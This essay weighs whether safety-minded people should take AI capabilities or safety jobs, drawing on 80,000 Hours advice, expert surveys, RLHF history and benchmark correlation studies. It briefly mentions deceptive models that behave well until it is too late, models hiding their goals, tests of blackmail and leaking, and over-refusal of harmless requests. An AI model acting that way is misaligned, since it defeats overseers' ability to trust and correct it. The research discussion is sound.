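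The argument also depends on when the slowdown happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is arguing for limits on his own industry. The overhang argument was a reason to hurry early to have more time later. If Amodei is right, that later period has begun, and people who speed up AI today do more harm than those who did so in 2023.

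Who builds transformative AI may matter as much as when it arrives. 80,000 Hours accepts that an unusually responsible company might reduce risk by staying ahead of careless ones, even if this leaves everyone with less time. The general reason, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

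The careful-leader argument justifies speeding up only if the leader is careful, uses its lead to slow down when it matters, and doesn't make rivals move faster by the same amount. 80,000 Hours thinks the last condition may or may not hold, since a leader's success encourages racing and its ideas leak, but the leader also competes with rivals for staff, chips and investment. Expert 9 in the survey called people who act on the argument "extremely irresponsible".

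As a first step in slowing down, Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from some critical level of capability. The waits would then delay reaching that level by at most 84 days, and probably less, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and wants governments and rival companies to join a larger slowdown. Until they do, Anthropic's staff can still argue that the company has to keep up, but they have little evidence yet that it would give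 up much of a lead.

### Which jobs speed things up

In its August 2024 overhaul, 80,000 Hours ranked kinds of capabilities work by how much they probably accelerate transformative AI. It put scaling first, meaning larger models, more data and more computing power, and said better algorithms and data might also matter a lot. It gave a lower rank to work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and building applications, but noted that good products attract investment.

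That ranking soon looked doubtful. Companies first *pretrain* a model to predict text, and *loss* measures how badly it predicts. They then train it further, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the move to models that reason at length.

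Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), he adds that large-scale reinforcement learning made models much more capable while barely changing their loss.

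An engineer who chose a reinforcement learning team in 2024 because it seemed less harmful than a pretraining team might therefore have joined the part of the company that was speeding AI up most. Pretraining then started to improve quickly again in 2026. A fixed ranking of teams is less useful for following the rule than asking what is currently holding back progress and whether the job would help remove it.

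### Whether someone else would do the work

*Replaceability* is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. AI companies get many applications, so people sometimes say that taking a harmful job at one makes no difference.

Suppose the engineer would do 10 units of work a year and the next-best candidate would do 8. If the company has only one vacancy, hiring her adds 2 units. If it hires everyone who is good enough, she adds all 10. In the first case, the rejected candidate goes somewhere else, perhaps to a rival AI company, and the full effect of hiring her depends on whom he displaces there.

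80,000 Hours thinks "someone else would do it anyway" is a weak excuse for taking a harmful job. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talent, so one more good applicant probably increases the amount of work done. The chain of replacements is also usually too hard to model to matter much in a decision.

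These are good reasons not to count the harm as zero, but she could reasonably count it as less than 10. She would then have to discount the job's direct benefits in the same way, because her replacement would have produced some of those too. She could discount the skills and contacts she gained by less, since her replacement might never have used them for safety. So replaceability strengthens the case for taking a job to gain skills and contacts more than the case for taking it because the work itself is useful.

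80,000 Hours also says there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it if you didn't. That could be a good reason to refuse a job, but it doesn't make the job more likely to backfire.

### What 11 experts thought

People have long disagreed about whether the benefits of such jobs outweigh the harm. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that also advance AI capabilities. It chose the people it thought best informed, partly for the variety of their views, and published the 11 answers it received anonymously, with only minor edits. 80,000 Hours thinks the answers probably represent the range of views in the wider group. But they are poor evidence of how many experts held each view, because people were chosen partly for variety and half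 of them didn't answer.

Experts 3, 5 and 9 opposed capabilities work, with narrow exceptions. Expert 7 was sceptical by default. Experts 1, 8, 10 and 11 were broadly in favour, most with conditions. Expert 2 defended safety research that overlaps with capabilities work, while Experts 4 and 6 thought the answer depended on the person or the project.

The two sides were closer on particular cases than this suggests. Expert 1 thought junior staff would probably do more good through what they learned than harm through what they built, but advised against raising money or creating hype for a company unless you really back it. Expert 11 favoured some capabilities jobs at large companies, but thought someone with an insight that could bring AGI forward by six months should probably keep it from their employer. On the other side, Expert 3 could accept capabilities research if alignment work required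 it and a careful team kept it strictly private. Expert 5, who thought nobody had a plan for surviving AGI, could accept a job at a company that kept its research closed and stayed behind the frontier. Several people on both sides worried most about spreading ideas and excitement.

The experts disagreed more about how much one person matters. Expert 10 thought an engineer's or researcher's effect on capabilities was usually small and easy to outweigh. Expert 9 replied, in effect, that a few top researchers account for much of the progress, so each one who moves to safety work both slows capabilities and advances safety.

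Expert 6 thought that calling a project "capabilities work" told you little about whether it was good or bad, and suggested asking instead:

- Does it remove a bottleneck on the way to AGI, for example by making it cheaper to train large models that understand the world?
- Will it encourage other people to invest more in AI, or in alignment?
- Will it make progress around the arrival of AGI slower or faster?
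- Does it make models more useful without making them more likely to pursue bad goals?
- Does it make new alignment research possible?
- How will people use the results, and who will see them?

Expert 6 advised people against work that removes a bottleneck, even if it would help their careers, unless it had a clear benefit for alignment or they took careful precautions. If work served alignment but also removed a bottleneck, Expert 6 recommended discussing it with others first, but expected most of them to decide to go ahead after talking it over. Expert 6 thought students shouldn't worry, because most student projects don't matter much.

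The engineer's new offer looks bad when judged by these questions. A cheaper way to train large models would remove a bottleneck, and rivals could use it too if the company published it. The offer would look better if the company kept the method secret and gave the resulting model to its safety researchers, but she would have to trust the company to do both.

The answers are now mostly of historical interest. 80,000 Hours ran two more surveys before overhauling its review in 2024, and it has kept the rule as a guide that isn't always decisive. Its current overview, *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* (updated September 2026), includes governance, technical safety research, fieldbuilding, security and hardware among its career paths. Expert 6 counted better hardware as bottleneck work, but someone with hardware expertise can also use it to advise a government.

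Some safety-minded people have meanwhile moved into AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining the company to help design the character of its Claude models. Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down is probably a bigger change, because he heads an AI company, and in 2022 mainly critics of the companies wanted less capabilities work.

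### An hour and a half a year

Expert 8 tried to estimate how much one researcher speeds up AI. In 2021 about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so one more researcher would add about 1/6,000 to the field's effort. If progress is proportional to effort, a year of her work would bring transformative AI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half. Someone as productive as 100 average researchers would bring it forward by about six days.

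The true figure could easily be several times larger or smaller. Most conference authors work on things that have little to do with transformative AI. If only 1,000 people did the work that mattered, each would, on average, bring transformative AI forward by almost nine hours a year. But doubling the number of researchers probably doesn't double progress, because they would have to share the same computers. If progress rises with the square root of labour, one extra person has half the effect.

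An hour and a half still matters because the stakes are so high. Suppose each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone. An hour and a half is 0.002 months, so a year's work adds 2 in a million to the risk. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 16,000 expected deaths.

Whether she should take the job depends on how much a lost month increases the risk and on what she gains from it. The table gives the added risk from one year's work, in chances per million.

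| Cost of a lost month | Average researcher | Researcher worth 100 average ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 2 | 200 |
| 1 percentage point | 20 | 2,000 |

If an average researcher learns enough in that year to later cut the risk by 10 in a million, the job does more good than harm as long as a lost month adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the risk.

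The exceptional researcher does far more harm, but she may also be 100 times better at safety work. If so, she later cuts the risk by 1,000 in a million, and the break-even point is still 0.5 points. Her talent is therefore no reason to refuse unless she is much better at building AI than at making it safe.

Nobody knows how much losing a month raises the risk. If the risk starts at 10% and would fall steadily to zero over ten extra years, a lost month adds about 0.08 percentage points to the risk, and the average researcher should take the job. If 18 extra months would halve a risk of 20%, which is one way to put numbers on Amodei's hopes, a lost month adds about 0.56 points, and she should narrowly refuse. The assumed benefit matters just as much. If what she learns is worth only 1 in a million, break-even falls to 0.05 points, and she should refuse in both cases.

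Expert 8 thought the benefits were likely to be much larger than the harm, but acknowledged that this relied on the belief that shortening timelines "today", meaning in the early 2020s, doesn't reduce safety much. Expert 8 also said the argument doesn't apply to large funders or whole companies, whose share of the field is far bigger than 1/6,000.

### When AI does part of the research

Expert 8's calculation counts only people, but AI systems now do part of the research. Opinion about how much this matters changed quickly during 2026. In May, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. In July, in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents alone had plausibly more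 than doubled what individual Anthropic researchers could do. He inferred this from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI.

In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports that METR now puts the ratio at roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

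The data don't support the conclusion that AI has made AI research seven times faster. Two indexes that combine many tests of ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break in trend. METR's suggested explanation, Techkoll reports, is that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, so their test scores can rise while loss barely changes. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI measured loss on only a small sample of unseen code, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

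gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this explanation, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply that research using computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If this explanation is right, the curve is evidence for the hardware overhang argument, because a delay in one part of AI research led to a sudden jump when the delay ended.

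Evidence from inside Anthropic bears more directly on whether AI is speeding up research. METR had unusually deep access to the company and estimated that its models' capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

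Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour would have to grow to double the pace of capabilities progress. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speedup in methods, or roughly four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she settles on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

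nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), doubts that AI caused the speed-up. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody gave AI assistance the credit. Anthropic may simply have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. The public evidence can't rule this out, and METR's reasons for thinking otherwise are among the redactions.

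Even if Cotra is right, the engineer's effect isn't ten times bigger. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, her share of the field is still 1/6,000, and a year of her work still brings AI forward by an hour and a half. If AI agents work mostly on their own, and computing power limits how many can run, she adds only her own labour. In that case, if agents do nine-tenths of the work, a year of hers brings AI forward by about nine minutes.

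Her effect doesn't necessarily grow over time, even though better AI helps to build better AI. If the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, reaching one level 90 minutes early means reaching every later level 90 minutes early, however much progress speeds up.

However, the average has probably become a worse guide to how much any particular person contributes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. If models still lack this kind of judgement, the people who decide what thousands of agents should work on may be worth far more than 100 average researchers, while people whose coding the agents can do may add almost nothing.

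A shortage of computing power could change which roles do the most harm. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if extra labour has already doubled the pace of AI progress, a shortage of computing power for experiments can't be as severe a limit as some economists thought, though it may become a severe limit later. If it does, another researcher will make little difference, and the people who raise money and buy chips will speed AI up more. The engineer could then do less harm on the model-training team than a colleague in fundraising.

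Limits on the companies themselves would change this calculation even more. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that each company commit to a series of limits based on loss and other measurements. The company wouldn't cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. If companies kept to this, an extra capabilities researcher might only help her employer reach the next limit sooner and wait there longer. Safety researchers would then be the ones bringing transformative AI forward, because their work would meet the milestones that let companies continue.

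## Safety research that also makes AI more capable

Safety researchers can speed up AI even if companies never agree to such limits. Suppose the engineer turns down the model-training job and joins the company's safety team. Her first project is to make the model follow long, complicated instructions more reliably. A model that does what its users mean will cause fewer accidents, but it is also a better product, so the company will earn more from it.

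She can't tell from the word "safety" in her job title which effect is bigger. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes three ways ordinary capabilities work gets labeled as safety work. People tend to count research as safety work if a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Companies under public pressure present better models as safer ones. Researchers applying to funders who care about safety have a reason to describe their projects as safety work.

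### Measuring the side effect

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) illustrates capabilities externalities with the example of a researcher who wants to raise a model's score on a safety test. She might raise only that score, or she might also raise the model's general capability, which would be the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't assume that it is bad, because a more intelligent system can avoid more mistakes. But such a system can also do more damage if it has bad goals or a malicious user.

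They ask safety researchers to measure how much a method improves both the safety property it targets and general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. Safety should improve by more than it would through ordinary progress. Suppose that, among existing models, every 10 extra points on a capability test come with 8 extra points on a safety test. The engineer's team compares three ways to improve a model.

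| Change | Capability gain | Safety gain | Safety gain to expect from capability alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model larger | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Method A | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Method B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Method A raises the safety score most and passes the test, even though it also makes the model much more capable. Method B improves safety most relative to its effect on capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that more cautious researchers should choose work like method B, which has little or no effect on capability.

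The test also affects which goals researchers choose. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (being right 70% of the time when 70% confident). AI companies already work hard on accuracy, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to concentrate on honesty and calibration.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are plenty of neglected problems to work on now, and that the rest of the field will improve capabilities anyway. Their reply is more convincing in 2026 than in 2022, because safety researchers can now study very capable models that other people have built.

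A bigger weakness is that the test only compares models in a laboratory. A method that barely changes a model's test scores could still make it sell much better, and the revenue could pay for a more capable successor.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known example of safety research with commercial value. A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. If someone asks it for a recipe, it may produce a list of similar requests, because web pages often contain such lists. Developers turn it into an assistant in stages, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes for newcomers:

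1. People write examples of good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 13,000 examples.
2. The model gives several answers to the same request, and people rank them.
3. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those rankings.
4. The first model answers new requests, and training makes it more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

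If the reward model gives two answers scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). A lead of 1.1 points means a 75% chance. Developers can therefore train a model towards qualities that people recognise but would struggle to write down as rules.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given some examples of what to do. InstructGPT had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so these comparisons don't show how much RLHF added.

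That became the main point of dispute after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano defended his 2017–2020 work on the method at OpenAI. He argued that researchers needed a working basic method before they could make progress on harder problems. For example, people can't always judge the consequences of what a model does, and a deceptive model might behave well until it is too late to stop it. Researchers can learn more about such failures by building a system than by arguing about it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge, also use many of the same components.

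Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work hadn't gone well with GPT-3. Debate and similar methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected before they became interesting, so he could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime.

One critic in the comments thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic guessed that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when people hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become. He thought training a model to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

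The evidence was hard to interpret. OpenAI had released one model trained mainly on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest, but OpenAI may also have changed the data. In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that was sometimes hostile to its users. The critic accepted an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the next best method didn't produce a viable product. Another reader thought Microsoft had just done a poor job, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF didn't.

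The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than their arguments suggest. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought artificial general intelligence forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. If bringing it forward by a month adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, as in one of the earlier examples, each day adds about 33 in a million. The added risk is then 230 to 920 in a million by Christiano's guess and 1,800 to 3,700 by the critic's. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI, including early work on training language models, had brought it forward by a few days. Three days would add about 100 in a million, so his work would have to reduce the risk by at least that much to make up for it, but neither he nor the critic estimated the benefits.

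Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that people have to weigh the harm against the benefits. This answers the argument, but it also means he can't dismiss the harm by saying that RLHF was inevitable.

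*What just happened?* makes a broader charge, that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI over the past decade and helped the three leading companies to push ahead "under the banner of safety". It argues that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning as a result. Christiano partly anticipated this. He thought the best argument that people like him had done harm was that they had helped to train language models at all. He thought RLHF itself mattered less.

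### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings, such as which parts store a fact or carry out a step of reasoning. Safety researchers hope to use it to catch models that hide their goals. But someone who understands why a model works may also be able to design a better one.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes a possible example. Interpretability researchers had found *induction heads*, parts of a model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and "Ada" appears again, induction heads make the model more likely to predict "Lovelace". This research helped inspire two new model designs, H3 and Hyena. Hyena's designers wrote that their work would not have been possible without research on how existing models work.

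The case study's author doubted that either design would shorten timelines much, because neither seemed likely to become the state of the art. Scientists also thank one another generously, so the acknowledgement doesn't prove that Hyena depended on interpretability. The author still took the risks of publishing more seriously afterwards.

A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* thought it was reasonable to hold back a result that probably advances capabilities, but saw no reason to be especially cautious about interpretability. That seems right given this evidence, which is much weaker than the evidence about RLHF. This view would need revising if developers could use interpretability tools to find out why a training run was going wrong.

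### Evaluations as training targets

Evaluations can make AI more capable because developers can train a model on anything they can score. Suppose the engineer joins the independent evaluator and writes 200 tasks that test whether a model can find flaws in software, each with a program that checks the answer. A developer who got hold of them could have a model attempt each task thousands of times and use the checking programs to reward every success.

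Developers can try to improve what a benchmark measures even without access to its tasks. Ren and colleagues say that benchmarks provide information that can guide policy, but also act as an implicit competition among developers. Hendrycks and Mazeika see this as an opportunity, because a good benchmark makes a research goal concrete and can attract a large community to it. Attracting more researchers helps if the goal is to make models harder to misuse, but is dangerous if the goal is to make them better at hacking.

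Researchers sometimes use a test for a different purpose than its creators intended. The creators of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, hoped it would help researchers study how people can get reliable answers from AI systems that know more than they do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead uses GPQA to measure how much a model knows.

Training on a safety test can also fail to make a model safer. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a test in which models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A model that labels every record "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested, even though all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer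 could therefore train a model to achieve a high score without improving its judgement.

The engineer can reduce these risks by keeping her tasks secret and publishing only the results. Companies rarely disclose everything they train on, so it is hard to know how much outside evaluations have helped them.

### The *Safetywashing* study

Ren and colleagues tested whether popular safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.

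Next they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always means a safer result.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
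| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
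| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly adds little that they don't already measure. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are strongly correlated with capability. They recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

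Calibration measures can differ greatly in how closely they correlate with accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had only 20.1%. Because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, it is misleading for comparing different models, though it can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

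A high correlation between capability and scores on a safety benchmark such as TruthfulQA means that more capable models tend to do better on it. It doesn't show whether training a model to do better on the benchmark also makes it more capable. To find that out, a researcher would have to test the same model's capability before and after the training, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. A high correlation is better evidence that the research is unnecessary, since the next model will probably improve anyway. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to choose problems that will remain as models grow.

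A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a project is harmless. Resistance to attacks is negatively correlated with capability, but a company may find it much easier to sell a model that resists them. Ren and colleagues also stress that a low correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality.

### Newer evidence on safety and capability

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics and bias often agreed more closely with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same subject. One question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated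 more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for presenting one part of BBQ as a safety measure.

Other results in the same study are a reason to treat all such correlations with care. Benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to agree, and sharing a format predicted agreement better than sharing a subject did. Wang and colleagues show that the choice of models matters too. Two of their safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

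Better behaviour and greater capability still often go together. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, resistance to manipulation and other behaviour under pressure. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour usually did well on the others. Among the 19 models with a score on Epoch AI's capability index, overall behaviour correlated with capability at 0.72, which accounts for about 52% of the variation.

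Part of that correlation may arise because the developers of the most capable models also work harder on how those models behave. Petrova and Burden found that closed models averaged 4.05 out of 5 and open ones 3.41, and they think the leading companies probably invest more in alignment training. When Wang and colleagues compared models from the same developer on tests of blackmail, leaking and resistance to attacks, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero.

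Research on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, gives more reason to think that safety needs work separate from improving capabilities. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more, though it calls this evidence preliminary. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning aimed at safety made agents substantially less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict.

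### Safety methods that companies will use

People who defend useful safety research say a method can't reduce risk unless developers use it. A company is more likely to adopt a method that improves its product, or at least doesn't make it worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly agree, because they want researchers to make safety features easier to add so that future designers include more of them. Christiano adds that a field that avoided everything useful would have little engineering experience when it needed to put its ideas into practice.

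For example, Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which annoys customers. A method that helped a model tell the two apart would make it both safer and easier to sell. In the 80,000 Hours survey, Expert 6 similarly said that alignment training in general makes a language model more useful without giving it a much better understanding of the world. Many people see that understanding as a main source of the danger.

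But the more a method improves a product, the more likely companies are to develop it without help from people worried about catastrophe. The argument is therefore strongest for methods that companies would use but wouldn't pay to invent, such as a cheaper way to monitor agents. It is weaker for making a model follow instructions, which any company that sells a chatbot has to do anyway.

### Questions to ask about a project

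Before she accepts a safety job, the engineer can ask about the project she would work on:

- Would someone who only wanted to build more powerful AI want the result?
- Has the team measured capability before and after, on the same model?
- Would the next, larger model probably improve by as much without the project?
- Who will be able to use the result, and will it work on other companies' models?
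- Who decides what to publish, and have they ever held anything back?
- If the team didn't do this work, would a product team do it?

*Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* uses a version of the first question, and treats technical work as risky if someone could use it to build more powerful AI within ten years. Refusing every such project would be a mistake, but these are the projects where the decision to publish matters most. If a result would help rivals train stronger models, she should want the team to share it only with people who need it for safety. The drawback of secrecy is that other companies can't adopt a safety method they don't know about.

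She should also ask for the publication policy before the work starts. In the 80,000 Hours survey, Expert 3 warned that teams promising to become secretive when it matters usually publish enough beforehand for others to work out their discoveries.

Her instruction-following project does badly on these questions. Product teams want the result, larger models will probably follow instructions better anyway, and rivals could copy a published method. She could ask to work instead on getting the model to admit when it has ignored an instruction. Petrova and Burden cite a finding from the honesty benchmark MASK that more capable models aren't generally more honest, so the company can't count on its next model to solve that problem.

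## Whether careful people should work at frontier AI companies

Even if the engineer gets to work on honesty, her employer is trying to build the technology she worries about, and her work and reputation will help it to some extent. She has to decide whether to help the company at all, and consider what would happen if everyone as worried as she is refused to work there.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

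80,000 Hours sums up its advice on working at a frontier AI company as "it's complicated". It thinks some of its readers could do more good there than anywhere else, but that some of the jobs might be extremely harmful. It favours four kinds of work:

- technical safety research and engineering, including interpretability and threat modelling (working out how AI could cause a catastrophe)
- some governance research and advocacy
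- designing the company's own rules for releasing systems safely
- information security

It argues that people in these jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Its main reservation is about governance work, where a company helps write the rules for itself and its competitors.

Its rule against speeding up AI excludes most other jobs, including communications and most operations work, unless readers trust the company. It makes some allowance for support jobs, such as helping a safety team coordinate with the rest of the company.

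To judge whether a company deserves that trust, it suggests looking at what the company spends money on and which deals it signs. These are better evidence than public statements or the opinions of staff, who tend to work there because they already believe in the company. It also recommends favoring companies that acknowledge catastrophic risks and have teams working on them. In 2024 it pointed readers to AI Lab Watch, a website that scored companies on safety and ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. However, it says commercial pressure is likely to make the companies behave more alike.

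The original June 2023 review said that "many" roles had high potential to reduce risk, while the current version says "some". 80,000 Hours explained that events in the intervening year had made it more concerned about working for these companies. As of September 2026, the review's last substantial update was dated August 2024, so readers have to reassess the companies for themselves.

80,000 Hours also has an indirect tie to the industry, which it discloses in a footnote. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. His wife, Daniela Amodei, owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

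### The case for joining

Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He says that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its rivals to try building it with what they know now.

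He joined anyway because other companies will keep trying, and he thinks Anthropic does more good than harm on average. A frontier company can study the most capable models, share evidence of danger, set an example for the industry and support regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and he feels worse about the world when he imagines it without the company. He admits that this comparison could mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing other work in that world, some of it possibly more useful.

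Carlsmith doesn't think that whether he should work at Anthropic depends on whether the company does good overall, because someone can do good work inside a harmful company. A job's value can be scored as the risk it reduces directly, plus its contribution to the company's success multiplied by how good or bad each unit of success is for the world. A job at a harmful company does good overall if the risk it reduces directly outweighs the harm it does by helping the company succeed.

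| Job | Direct benefit | Contribution to success | Total if success is worth +1 | Total if −1 | Total if −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Safety research | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| Communications | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 | −10 |

The communications job is good only if the company's success is good. The safety research job can still do good at a moderately harmful company, but it backfires if each unit of the company's success does more than 1.5 units of harm. Carlsmith is right that a company being harmful doesn't settle whether someone should work there, though it would if the harm were large enough.

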